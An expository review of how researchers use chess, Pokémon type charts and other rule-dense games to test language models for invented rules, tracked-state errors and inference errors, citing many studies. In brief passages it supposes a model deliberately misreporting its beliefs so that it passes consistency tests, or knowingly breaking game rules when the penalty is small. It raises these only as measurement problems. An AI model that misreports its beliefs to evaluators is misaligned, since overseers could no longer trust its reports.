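# Rule-dense games as tests of language models: invented rules and tracked state

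## Games with written rules as tests of language models

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of writing, and in the process it learns grammar, facts and a fair amount about how people play games. Since about 2020, researchers have used games to test these models, often because many games have rules explicit enough for a second program to check what a model writes about them. For example, if a model moves a chess bishop straight up a column, the program can mark the move as illegal without anyone having to judge whether it was reasonable.

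This makes games a convenient place to study hallucination, in which language models sometimes produce statements that are fluent and plausible but false. Identifying what is false in a legal or medical answer can take an expert, while in chess a few lines of code can do it. The hallucination of most interest in games is the invented rule, which is a rule that a model states or acts on but that the game does not contain.

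### Playing through text

A language model receives a prompt, which is text sent by a person or a program, and returns more text. To let a model play chess, a program writes the position into the prompt, asks for a move, picks the move out of the reply, updates the board and sends the next prompt.

A language model playing chess can draw on its training and its prompt. The rulebooks, game records, forum arguments and beginners' mistakes in its training text left traces in its numerical weights, but it cannot consult the original pages. The prompt contains whatever applies to the current game, such as the position and perhaps the rules. These two sources can conflict. If a prompt describes a chess variant in which knights move like kings, nearly everything the model absorbed in training favours the ordinary knight's move.

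In this research, the *state* of a game is everything true of it at one moment. In chess, the state includes where the pieces are, whose turn it is, and facts the board doesn't show, such as whether a king has already moved and so lost the right to castle. A *legal move* is one that the rules allow in that state. For example, a bishop can move from f1 to b5 only if the squares between are empty, so a pawn on e2 would block it.

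The *engine* is the program that holds the true rules and the true state. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) lists the parts such a program needs: a function that takes a state and a move and returns the next state, one that returns the legal moves, and one that checks whether the game is over. Chess players also use the word for programs like Stockfish, which evaluate millions of positions per second to find the best move (Kelly, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, 2026). In tests of language models, the engine acts as a referee and doesn't need to play well.

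A *rule table* is a finite list of rules or values that settles any question of a certain kind. The standard example is the type chart of Pokémon, a series of games in which creatures fight with attacks of 18 types. The chart has 18 × 18 = 324 cells, and each gives the number by which the game multiplies the damage of one type of attack against one type of creature. For an Electric attack, the number is 2 against a Water creature and 0 against a Ground creature.

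*Thinking* is a setting where a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. For example, the model might list every piece that attacks its king, then discard the moves that leave the king in check.

A *scaffold*, or harness, is software built around a model to help it with a task, roughly as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines the term. A simple one for chess might paste a list of legal moves into each prompt. In one chess competition, *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) attributes 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, to illegal moves. By February 2026, two newer Gemini 3 models led the chess ranking on the same platform, and Kelly reports a significant gain over the 2.5 series. The ranking does not show how much of the gain came from fewer illegal moves and how much from better chess.

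### A position as a line of text

Chess suits text models partly because chess players had already turned the game into text. Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, fits a position on one line. Suppose White and Black have each made three moves: 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. d4 h6. The FEN is then

`r1bqkbnr/pppp1pp1/2n4p/4p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4`

Slashes separate the eight rows, starting from Black's side of the board. Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's, with N for knight because K is the king. Digits are numbers of empty squares, so the third row, `2n4p`, means two empty squares, a black knight, four empty squares and a black pawn. After the board, `w` means that White is to move, and `KQkq` means that both players still have the right to castle on both sides. The hyphen means that no pawn has just made the two-square advance that would permit an *en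 passant* capture. The last two numbers are the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move and the number of the current move.

A FEN records nearly the whole state of a chess game. It omits earlier positions, which matter because a player may claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time.

Chess moves are usually written in standard algebraic notation, or SAN, which gives the letter of the piece and the square it goes to, so `Bb5` is a bishop move to b5. Pawns have no letter, `x` marks a capture, `+` marks a check and `O-O` is castling on the king's side. SAN is compact because it leaves out information that a reader can work out from the position, such as the square the knight came from in `Nf3`. Another format, UCI, gives both the starting and ending squares, as in `f1b5`.

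The choice of notation can affect a test's results. A reply of "bishop to b5" may be a legal move, but an engine that accepts only standard algebraic notation (SAN) cannot parse it, and a poorly designed test would count it as illegal.

### Why the labels are exact

Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, an August 2025 post introducing a public platform where models play each other, argues for games over fixed question sets and human judges. Fixed questions may leak into training text, so a high score may reflect memory. Human judges avoid that problem but bring their own preferences. Games avoid both problems, at least in principle, because the rules define success and new positions never run out. Google was promoting its own platform, but the argument doesn't depend on that platform. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) also cites the precise rules of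 games, which programmers can easily encode.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hallucination, takes a position from a puzzle on the chess site Lichess and plays random legal moves from it, 14 by default. It then shows the model the board as a grid of characters, the side to move and the position in FEN (a standard text notation), and asks a question about the position. Code computes the right answer, such as whether a move is legal or a piece is pinned (unable to move without exposing its king), so no person has to label anything. The benchmark asks each question about 50 different positions.

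The random moves save labour and also make it harder for a model to rely on the habits of human players. People tend to bring knights out early, castle their kings and put rooks on open columns, so a model that has learned these habits can name legal moves in a typical position without applying any rule. Fourteen random moves usually lead to a position that no sensible pair of players would reach, where those habits are much less useful. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, goes further and sets aside a separate test made entirely of random legal play. Since the rules are the same in both kinds of game, a model that does well on human games and badly on random ones has probably learned how people play better than it has learned which moves are legal.

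Researchers can also change a game's rules, which few other subjects allow. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tests models on 35 games, including ordinary checkers, a version with compulsory jumps, one with new goals, and two smaller versions. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* uses ten games, four of them invented for the paper, so no training text can have described those four.

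For *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), several models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, invented more than 2,000 candidate games and wrote them as rule specifications. The researchers discarded games on which trial models succeeded more than 90% or less than 10% of the time, along with others whose results looked suspicious. They then removed about 70 by hand as ambiguous or badly calibrated, leaving 474. This filtering is sensible for comparing models with one another, but it partly determines the failure rate on the remaining games, so that rate doesn't estimate how often models fail at new games in general.

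An engine's verdict is exact only relative to the engine's code, which can differ from the English rulebook the model has usually read. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), a set of 50 generated strategy games, automatic checks raised 82 flags, and the researchers settled each one by replaying the game. They found an engine bug affecting two games and, in 12 games, the same sentence about a hidden cost, which conflicted with the statement that both players' chips were public. A model that followed that sentence could look as if it had made up a rule.

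The errors in that case had little effect on the results. After correcting the text and code, the researchers reran 542 matches, and the models made the same decision as before 84 to 94% of the time, compared with 88 to 97% when they answered an identical prompt twice. No model changed tier. Still, when a model surprisingly seems to invent a rule in a newly generated game, it makes sense to reread the rulebook before blaming the model. Such errors are much less likely in chess, whose rules and software have had decades of scrutiny.

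### What makes a game rule-dense

A rule-dense game has many separate rules, with exceptions and interactions among them, that are hard to guess from general knowledge. Rule density is different from difficulty. Go, for example, is very hard to play well, but its rules fit on a page.

The Pokémon type chart is a small example of all of this. Most people could guess that Water beats Fire, but few could guess that Bug attacks do double damage to Psychic creatures or that Dragon attacks do nothing to Fairy ones. A creature may also have two types, in which case the game multiplies their two values from the chart. An Electric attack therefore does four times its normal damage to a creature that is both Water and Flying, and none to one that is both Water and Ground. Some creatures also have special abilities that override the chart. Trading card games have even denser rules, since the text on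 each card is a small rule that may suspend a general one. Chess is somewhere in the middle, with six kinds of piece, plus castling, *en passant*, promotion and several ways to draw.

A rule-dense game is a better test of whether a model applies the rules or guesses them, because plausible guesses are wrong more often than in a game with few rules. There is also some evidence that rule structure itself makes games harder for models. The general game playing study computed an index of rule structure for each of its 35 games, separately for the rules that produce the next state and for those that define legal moves. Models tended to do worse on games with a higher index, with correlations between about −0.3 and −0.5. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study covered few games and these correlations were among the strongest for the many properties the researchers compared.

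### Chess and GPT-2

Feldman and Bucchiarone (2020), in *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, made the first careful count of a language model's illegal chess moves. They wanted to know whether a language model could serve as a sociological instrument, standing in for the beliefs of the people who wrote its training text, and they used chess because they could check the model's output against the truth. They further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on about 23,000 chess games that a program had rewritten as English sentences, such as "White moves pawn from e2 to e4." Then they had it write fragments of new games, extracted 156,316 moves, and tested each against the movement rules for its piece.

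Only 503 moves, or 0.32%, broke the rules, but the errors clustered by piece and increased when the researchers trained further copies of the model on less text. The training collections ranged from 50,000 to about 820,000 lines.

| Piece | Share of moves in human games | Illegal moves, largest collection | Illegal moves, smallest collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 26.2% | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| King | 12.5% | 0.10% | 1.38% |
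| Rook | 16.7% | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| Knight | 16.7% | 0.15% | 29.01% |
| Bishop | 15.0% | 0.35% | 63.13% |
| Queen | 12.1% | 2.04% | 38.13% |

The average error rate across the six pieces rose from 0.47% to 22%. Feldman and Bucchiarone suggest that errors depend on how often a piece moves in the training games and on how many squares it can reach. Frequency alone doesn't explain the errors, because kings and queens move about equally often in the human games, yet the queen's error rate was about twenty times the king's. Rooks and bishops also move with similar frequency, but with little training text the model got most bishop moves wrong and almost all rook moves right. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a rook's move changes either the row or the column, while a bishop's changes both. In text, a rook going from a1 to a8 keeps its letter, whereas a bishop's letter and number must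 change by the same amount.

It is easy to read too much into the low overall rate, because a fragment that opens with "In move 20" doesn't give the complete position. The check could confirm that a bishop moved diagonally, but not whether a pawn was in the way. *The Chess Transformer*, another GPT-2 project from 2020, raised the broader question of whether such a model had learned anything about the game or was merely parroting it.

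Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, tested whether a language model could track the position on the board. They trained a model of GPT-2's design from scratch on only move sequences in UCI notation, using up to 200,000 games. With this notation, if the model is given the six half-moves of the example above followed by the square `f1`, the next square it produces is where it would move the bishop. An answer of g1 suggests that the model has failed to track what kind of piece is on f1, since no bishop moves that way. An answer of g2 suggests that it has failed to track the white pawn already there. With enough training games, the model identified piece locations and legal moves with high accuracy. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) later generalised the idea of checking each claim against known rules and a known state,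 which is the starting point for a formal account of these errors.

Both GPT-2-style models were trained specifically on chess. The general-purpose models that researchers test now learned chess, Pokémon and card games as a by-product of training on vast amounts of text, and their knowledge may be incomplete or mix different versions of the rules. Do these models invent rules, or do their errors mostly have other causes? Does the frequency of a game or rule in training text predict where they make mistakes? When a scaffold supplies the legal moves or checks the answers, does it fix the weakness or only hide it?

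## What causes an illegal move: wrong rule, wrong state or wrong inference

Suppose a language model tries to move a chess bishop through one of its own pawns. It may be using a false rule that lets bishops jump, it may have the right rule but have lost track of the pawn, or it may have both right and fail to apply the rule to the position. The engine rejects the move in every case, so a count of illegal moves doesn't show how often models invent rules. To measure that, researchers need to define each type of error and find a way to tell them apart.

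### Error against a reference world

The word "hallucination" isn't much help on its own because researchers use it in different ways. If a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a model might still reply that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who studies factual questions may see nothing wrong. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a position paper from December 2025, uses this example to argue that researchers should first specify the world they check an answer against.

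The paper calls that world the *reference world model* and writes it as W = (S, H, R). S is the set of possible states. H is the set of possible histories, such as instructions, dialogue or a log of moves. R is the set of rules that determine which states and histories can occur together. The definition then adds three parts:

- The *view function* V(W, x) selects what the model can see of the world when it receives the input x. In chess this could be the board alone, the board with all the moves so far, or a written commentary.
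- The *conflict policy* P settles which source wins when two disagree. If a prompt describes a variant in which knights move like kings, P would normally rank the prompt above the ordinary rules of chess.
- The *truth function* T takes a single claim and returns true, false or unknown.

A reply contains a hallucination if T returns "false" for at least one of its claims. In the paper's chess example, the false claim is that White can capture Black's queen in one move, when a pawn stands in the way. The HalluWorld benchmark uses a program to check thousands of such claims.

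The definition deliberately excludes some mistakes, such as planning errors. If a web page has buttons for "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", a model that tries to click "Submit" is hallucinating, because the page has no such button. A model that sees both buttons correctly but clicks the wrong one has made a planning error.

For games, this is a good start but too coarse. A wrong rule and a wrong position both count as inaccurate world models, and either could have led to the false claim about the queen. The formal test also uses only what a model writes, whereas the paper explains it in terms of incorrect beliefs, and a model that bluffs writes something it doesn't believe. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a war game in which DeepSeek V4 Pro told its opponent, GLM 5.2, that it had 25 units of uranium, the amount needed for a bomb, when it had 24. GLM 5.2 accepted a draw. T would mark the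 claim false whether DeepSeek had miscounted or lied.

### Four kinds of error

Let L(R, s) be the set of legal moves under the rules R in the state s. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, use a similar set, with the sequence of moves so far in place of the state. They call a model *sound* if it picks a legal move after every valid sequence. None of the 24 small chess models they trained was sound.

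"Every" is a strict requirement, and the rate of illegal moves depends on the positions tested as much as on the model. One of their models, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves the model rated most likely. The figure rose to 97% when the opponent chose legal moves to provoke an error.

Let R′ be the rules and s′ the state that the model is working from. Nobody has found a list of rules inside a language model, so R′ and s′ are shorthand for whatever rules and state best account for its answers and moves. "Belief" has the same loose sense below. The table applies the notation to a bishop on f1 that cannot reach b5 because a white pawn on e2 blocks it.

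| Error | What is wrong | How the model comes to play the bishop to b5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule error | R′ differs from R | It has a rule that bishops may jump over their own pawns |
| State error | s′ differs from s | It has the pawn on e4, where it no longer blocks the bishop |
| Inference error | R′ and s′ are right, but the model works out L(R, s) wrongly | It has the pawn on e2 and the rule about blocking, and still counts b5 as reachable |
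| Format error | The engine cannot read the reply, or reads a different move from the one meant | It means a legal move, but the engine reads its text as a move to b5 |

Format errors are the easiest to separate, and they can be very common. *LLM CHESS* (2025) separately counts replies in which its program could find no valid action and readable requests for illegal moves. Across a subset of 76 models, unreadable replies made up 62.1% of these mistakes, and illegal moves made up the other 37.9%.

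Inference errors are harder to recognise because they can look exactly like invented rules. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, models received the rules of a game called battlebrushes in a formal language. Pieces in this game move only in the four cardinal directions, but the models tended to propose diagonal moves. The researchers suggest that the models may have had trouble combining the rule for legal moves with the condition it relies on, "adjacent", which the game's description defines separately. The models could also have invented a rule that allows diagonal moves, and it's impossible to tell from the moves alone which explanation is right.

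In Ricci's war game, the engine's records help explain why models made illegal moves. In June 2026, 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played 54 matches on a grid where each side sees only the cells near its own units and buildings. The engine rejected 295 of their 5,258 actions as illegal and recorded a reason for each. In 101 cases the model had targeted a cell outside its field of view, in 55 it had given orders to a unit it didn't have, and in 14 it had attacked a cell with no valid enemy target. Ricci classes these three groups, about 58% of the illegal actions, as failures to track a partly hidden state.

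That is a reasonable first estimate, but a rejection reason only identifies the condition that a move failed, not why the model made the mistake. Ricci counts the 35 attempts to build on an occupied cell as rule errors, but a model could easily know that rule and overlook the building. Conversely, a model that attacks a cell it can't see may have missed the rule that it must scout first. The true share of state errors could therefore be higher or lower than 58%.

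### When an error counts as a rule

A model that makes a rule error may be applying a *variant rule*, a real rule from another version of the game, rather than an invented one. For example, an ordinary piece may capture backwards in international draughts but not in English draughts (American checkers), so a model that captures backwards in checkers is applying a variant rule. A researcher has to check the other versions before calling a rule invented.

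Other errors come from chance rather than a wrong rule. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a legal move one time and an illegal one the next. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, measured something close to this in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. They took failed games played by a compressed version of the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, restored the board and conversation at four decision points, and let the model continue ten times from each without help. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts. A level takes many moves, so this isn't the error rate for a single move, but it is a good reason not to conclude from one failure that the model has a rule wrong.

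A model may also deliberately break a rule it understands. In Ricci's game, an illegal action uses up only one of the three actions available each turn, so a model loses little by trying one. Correct answers about the rules and the state wouldn't show whether the model broke the rule deliberately or made an inference error. Raising the penalty and checking whether the illegal moves stop would be more informative.

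It makes sense to say that a model has a false rule only if it states the rule when asked or makes the same error across different positions where the rule would matter. The second condition covers rules that a model follows but doesn't put into words. It also takes few trials to rule out chance. If a model makes a given error one time in five, independently each time, the chance of it making that error in all of five positions is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

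*LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the board game Ludo, reports an error that partly meets the second condition. The model Qwen-Plus made illegal moves in 4% of all positions, but in 43% of those where the dice would carry a piece past the finish square, which it must reach exactly. Random errors wouldn't cluster in these positions. But a model that lacked the rule would probably fail in more than 43% of them, and a model that knew the rule but miscounted squares would produce the same kind of cluster. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask Qwen-Plus whether a piece may overshoot.

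The repeated positions should also come from separate conversations. In tasks with made-up grammar rules, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that a model could settle on its own reading of a rule for the rest of a run, then adopt another in the next. Five identical errors in one conversation may therefore be one error the model copied four times.

### An Electric attack on a Grass Pokémon

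*PokemonChat* (Cabello, Li and Chalkidis, 2023) includes a small part of the Pokémon type chart, enough for a worked example. The rows are attacks and the columns are the creatures they hit.

| Attack | Electric | Water | Grass | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Water | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Grass | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fire | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose the opponent has just replaced a Water Pokémon with a Grass one. The model chooses an Electric attack and calls it "super-effective", the game's term for a damage multiplier above 1. The attack is legal, so the engine carries it out, but the multiplier is 0.5, so the model's claim is false. We can analyze this error in the same way as an illegal move, with the damage multiplier in place of the set of legal moves.

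Two different mistakes would lead to these words. The model may correctly identify its opponent as a Grass Pokémon but have 2 as the multiplier for Electric against Grass, which is a rule error. Or it may have the whole type chart right, including the 2 for Electric against Water, but still treat the Water Pokémon as its opponent, which is a state error.

To separate them, the experimenter saves the conversation as it stood just before the move, makes two copies, and asks one question in each:

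- **Rule:** By what number does the game multiply the damage of an Electric attack on a Grass Pokémon?
- **State:** What type is the opponent's active Pokémon now?

The rule question doesn't mention the current battle, and the state question doesn't mention attacks, so neither reveals the answer to the other. Answers of "2" and "Grass" point to a rule error, while "0.5" and "Water" point to a state error. If both answers are right, the model either failed to combine them or made a one-off mistake.

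Suppose an experimenter collects 40 errors of this kind. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

| | State answer right ("Grass") | State answer wrong ("Water") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule answer right (0.5)** | 7 (inference error or slip) | 18 (state error) | 25 |
| **Rule answer wrong (2)** | 11 (rule error) | 4 (both wrong) | 15 |
| **Total** | 18 | 22 | 40 |

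Without the questions, all 40 moves might look like cases of a model inventing a type rule. The answers show a wrong rule in only 15 cases, and the best estimate is that it caused the move in 11 of them. In the other four, the model also gets the state wrong. It thinks it is facing a Water Pokémon, so it has no reason to use the Electric-against-Grass cell of the type chart. The state error is enough to explain those four moves, even though the model also holds a false rule.

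The experimenter should ask the model the same questions in battles where it faced a Grass Pokémon and chose sensibly. If it gives the wrong multiplier just as often there, the wrong answers in the table explain very little.

### Whether models act on the rules they state

The method assumes that the rule a model states is the rule behind its move, and there is good evidence that this assumption can be wrong. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Google's Gemma2 27B on choosing among several options with unknown payoffs. The model first had to write out a standard formula for scoring the options and calculate the scores. Its calculations pointed to the right option in 89% of cases, but its choices didn't reliably follow them. The paper calls this the *knowing-doing gap*.

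Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar gap for the state. They had gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025, walk through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases the model walked into a wall, although it correctly answered in a separate query that the wall was there. The researchers selected these cases because they were failures, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. They would fall in the top left cell of the two-by-two table, with the inference errors, which seems right.

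The more damaging possibility is that a model recites the correct multiplier, 0.5, but consistently plays as if it were 2. Questions about the rule would then fail to reveal the error. The best general evidence against this is that strong models' statements and actions agree fairly well. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about the same case, such as whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf. They then tested whether a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict all its responses. For the most capable models, it predicted them well. In the best of these, the answer to one plain request for a probability captured over 90% of that predictive power. Weak models were much less consistent.

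Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, reached a more guarded conclusion with medical diagnoses. Knowing a model's decision as well as its stated probability made it easier to predict the patient's real condition, which wouldn't happen if the probability contained everything behind the decision. The prediction error fell by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also point out that passing such a test only means that the test found no inconsistency. A model that misreported its beliefs on purpose could pass too.

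These experiments concern uncertain facts, which differ from entries in a type chart, so a more direct test is to change a rule. For example, the prompt could state that in this battle Electric attacks do double damage to Grass and half damage to Water. A model that acts on the rules it states should then recite the new numbers and change its attacks to match. If it recites the new chart but keeps playing by the old one, the rules it states don't reliably predict its moves.

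Familiar knowledge can interfere with learning altered rules. In *SciGame* (2026), nine models had to work out scientific laws from observations. With the original laws, they succeeded in 58.6% of "historical" tasks and 21.3% of "temporal" ones. With altered laws, they did better on the temporal tasks than the historical ones. The researchers suggest that the models' familiarity with the original laws kept them from accepting the changes. Even GPT-6 Astra, choosing its own experiments, succeeded in only 16.7% of the temporal tasks with altered laws. Discovering a law is much harder than reading one in a prompt, but the experimenter should still confirm that the model can state the altered chart before drawing conclusions from its moves.

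Some researchers try to avoid the problem with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activations. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) applied probes to OthelloGPT, a model that learned the board game Othello from sequences of moves. The probes separated legal from illegal moves, and one type of violation from another. Probes might one day sort errors without any questions, but for now they have much the same weakness as questions, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Balogh and Jelasity found that the board positions their probes extracted played no causal part in the predictions of most of their chess models. By contrast, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening the internal representation of a belief the model had not selected consistently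 pushed its decision towards that belief.

### Whether the question changes the move

Asking the two questions before the model moves may change the move, because a rule question can correct the error it is meant to diagnose. In PokemonChat, Cabello and colleagues described a battle between a Fire and a Water Pokémon under harsh sunlight to the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. The model replied that the weather made no significant difference, although sunlight strengthens Fire attacks and weakens Water ones. When they reran the conversation but asked about weather first, the model got the battle right.

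A badly worded question can also create an error. The same ChatGPT had correctly described Water as strong against Fire, but when the researchers insisted on the opposite, it apologised and agreed. That model is long out of date, but Okcu and colleagues found something similar in gpt-oss-20b when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that its second-choice action was correct. The sentence switched the model's choice every time when the model had put less than 70% of its probability on the action it would otherwise have taken, and in 62.5% of cases even when it had put 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases, which suggests that a plain question does some harm, but far less than a leading one.

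One way to measure the effect is to ask the model the same thing before and after an intervening task. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) does this, recording both what the model states and what it does. For the Pokémon example, the experimenter could compare the model's moves with and without a preceding rule question.

Keeping the questions and the move in separate conversations, as Yamin and colleagues did, is usually simpler and prevents the questions from affecting the move. Okcu and colleagues object that a separate query may bring out information that the model never used to make the decision. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this problem could be serious. They let Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times from the same starting point, then asked each copy for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came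 from differences in the reasoning the copies had written. So even if a fresh copy answers "Grass", the copy that chose the Electric attack might have answered differently.

The best remedy is to copy the conversation and the model's reasoning up to, but not including, the move, and to ask each question in many copies. If 18 of 20 copies answer "Water", a state error is very likely. If the answers split evenly, the model had no settled view of the state, and the case doesn't belong in any one cell of the table. This method requires access to the model's full reasoning, which commercial developers don't always provide.

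### When the causes mix

The two-by-two table also assumes that each error has a separate cause. This is often false in a long game because a player uses the rules to update the state. Suppose a model applies a false rule that castling moves only the king. When its opponent castles, the model keeps the rook in the corner in its tracked position, and ten moves later it tries to capture a rook that isn't there. The rule question about captures and the state question about the rook will indicate a state error, although the false castling rule caused it.

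Training can also make these causes harder to tell apart. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that give answers that may be right for games in their training text but wrong for the current board. Such a model has the wrong state, but the error comes from patterns in its training text rather than from a failure to update the state.

A poor scoring method makes this worse. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) revisits an earlier experiment in which a model rewrote a text, replacing certain words according to rules. The scoring program compared each line of the answer with the same-numbered line of the correct version. If the model skipped a line, the program could mark later replacements wrong even when they followed the rules. The new study measures losing one's place separately from misapplying a rule, which is very close to separating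 state errors from rule and inference errors.

The experimenter can print the true state before every move, so that an earlier mistake about the rules can't carry over into the current position. Most of the remaining errors should then come from rules or inference. If the aim is to study how the model tracks the state for itself, the experimenter can instead trace each error back to the first point where the model's account of the game goes wrong.

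An experimenter can also supply one missing fact and see whether the error goes away, a check that doesn't rely on the model's answers. In the Pokémon example, the model would choose again with the sentence "The opponent's Pokémon is a Grass type", then with the correct multiplier, then with both. If the sentence about the type is enough to correct the move, the model had the wrong state. If only the multiplier helps, it had the wrong rule. If the model still chooses Electric when given both facts, the most likely explanation is an inference error.

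Aioanei and colleagues ran a similar test on ARC-AGI-3. They went back to the request where the model had made a serious error and had it reply 16 times with no help, 16 times with general advice to check its work, and 16 times with a note giving the fact it had missed. In one game, where the model had misread a single cell, its next step matched that of a successful player once without help, never with the advice, and eight times with the note. In another, it matched in about half the replies without help, three with the advice, and 15 with the note. The researchers had chosen eight levels on which one attempt had gone much worse than another. In six of the worse attempts, the model had already found a useful rule but then misread or wrongly compared evidence already in its own output.

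## Rules recalled from training: type charts and mixed-up versions

If a prompt describes a Pokémon battle but leaves out the type chart, the model must rely on what it remembers of the chart from training. The simplest way to find out how much it remembers is to ask about every cell.

In February 2024, Hu, Huang and Liu (2024), in *POKÉLLMON*, tested how well Meta's LLaMA-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 knew the Pokémon type chart. They had built software that let language models fight Pokémon battles, and they noticed that the models sometimes explained their moves with type advantages that don't exist, or got real ones backwards. So for all 324 combinations of attack type and creature type, they asked the models whether the attack does double, standard, half or no damage. The three models are long out of date, and their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The test is still worth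 going through in detail because scores like these are easy to misread.

### Asking about all 324 cells

Each entry in the table gives the number of times the model answered "double", "standard", "half" and "none", in that order. Bold marks the correct answers.

| True multiplier | LLaMA-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (51 cells) | **5**, 46, 0, 0 | **0**, 0, 49, 2 | **37**, 8, 5, 1 |
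| 1 (204 cells) | 25, **179**, 0, 0 | 2, **6**, 185, 11 | 0, **185**, 17, 2 |
| 0.5 (61 cells) | 15, 46, **0**, 0 | 0, 2, **57**, 2 | 3, 24, **32**, 2 |
| 0 (8 cells) | 1, 7, 0, **0** | 0, 0, 7, **1** | 0, 0, 0, **8** |
| Correct | 184 (57%) | 64 (20%) | 262 (81%) |

Hu and colleagues report GPT-4's accuracy as 84.0%, which would require 272 correct answers, but their published counts add up to 262, or 80.9%. Each row has the right total, so the mistake is probably in the percentage.

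Standard damage accounts for 204 cells of the chart, or 63%, so a program that always answered "standard" would have scored higher than LLaMA-2 did. LLaMA-2 answered "double" 46 times and was right five times. Placing those 46 answers at random would have got about seven right.

GPT-3.5 scored 20%, answering "half" for 298 of the 324 cells. Those answers were right 19% of the time, which is also the share of all cells where "half" is correct. Its answers hardly depended on the question, so they aren't evidence that it had learned any chart, even a wrong one. It may just have preferred option C, the letter for "half". Asking again with the options in a different order would settle that.

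The average of the accuracies on the four kinds of cell is a fairer score, because a model that always gives the same answer then gets exactly 25%. LLaMA-2 scores 24%, GPT-3.5 27% and GPT-4 79%. LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 therefore showed no real sign of knowing the chart, although LLaMA-2 had almost three times as many correct answers as GPT-3.5.

GPT-4 clearly recalled a lot of the type chart. The best evidence is that it answered "none" only 13 times, and those answers included all eight matchups that do no damage. Some of these can be guessed, since a punch ought to pass through a ghost, but others, such as a Dragon attack on a Fairy type, cannot.

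### Forgotten rules and invented ones

GPT-4 made 62 errors. In 32 of them, it answered "standard" where the chart has some effect, which is what a model would do if it couldn't recall the entry and defaulted to the most common value. In 19 cases, it called a standard attack weak or useless. It got the direction wrong nine times, for example by calling a double-damage attack weak, and twice it answered that an attack did no damage when it did half.

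The 19 false effects and nine reversals, about 9% of the 324 cells, are the best candidates for invented rules. A model whose 62 errors were all forgotten effects would also score 81%, as would one whose errors were all reversals. In a battle, the first would miss opportunities, while the second would pick some of the worst attacks available.

Even the 28 cells are only candidates, because each is a single answer. It would also help to know which cells they were, since a model that invents a rule may well invent a general one. Two such rules would be easy to believe:

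- **If one type is strong against another, the second is weak against the first.** This works for Water and Fire, Fire and Grass, and Grass and Water. But Electric attacks do double damage to Water creatures, while Water attacks do standard damage to Electric ones.
- **Every type resists itself.** This is true of nine types, including Fire, Water, Grass and Electric. Seven others take standard damage from their own type, and Ghost and Dragon take double.

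A model that used one of these rules would get a predictable set of cells wrong, and might state the rule if asked to explain. Such a rule could explain some of the 17 cells where GPT-4 answered "half" instead of "standard", but the published totals don't identify the cells.

Correct answers can also be misleading, because a model could guess some cells, such as Water on Fire, without remembering them. The most useful cells for testing memory are those where common sense suggests the wrong answer. For example, metal conducts electricity, so a model might guess that Electric attacks are strong against Steel creatures, but they do standard damage.

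The earlier experiments by Cabello and colleagues have this problem. The December 2022 version of ChatGPT correctly predicted five of six battles between creatures of different types, but the experiments used only Fire, Water, Grass and Electric, and many of those matchups can be guessed from common sense. Their attempts to mislead the model are more informative. ChatGPT accepted a false claim about Water and Fire, but it rejected an extra type called Rubber all five times they insisted on it. It seems to have been harder to mislead about which types exist than about how they interact, even for the interaction that is easiest to guess.

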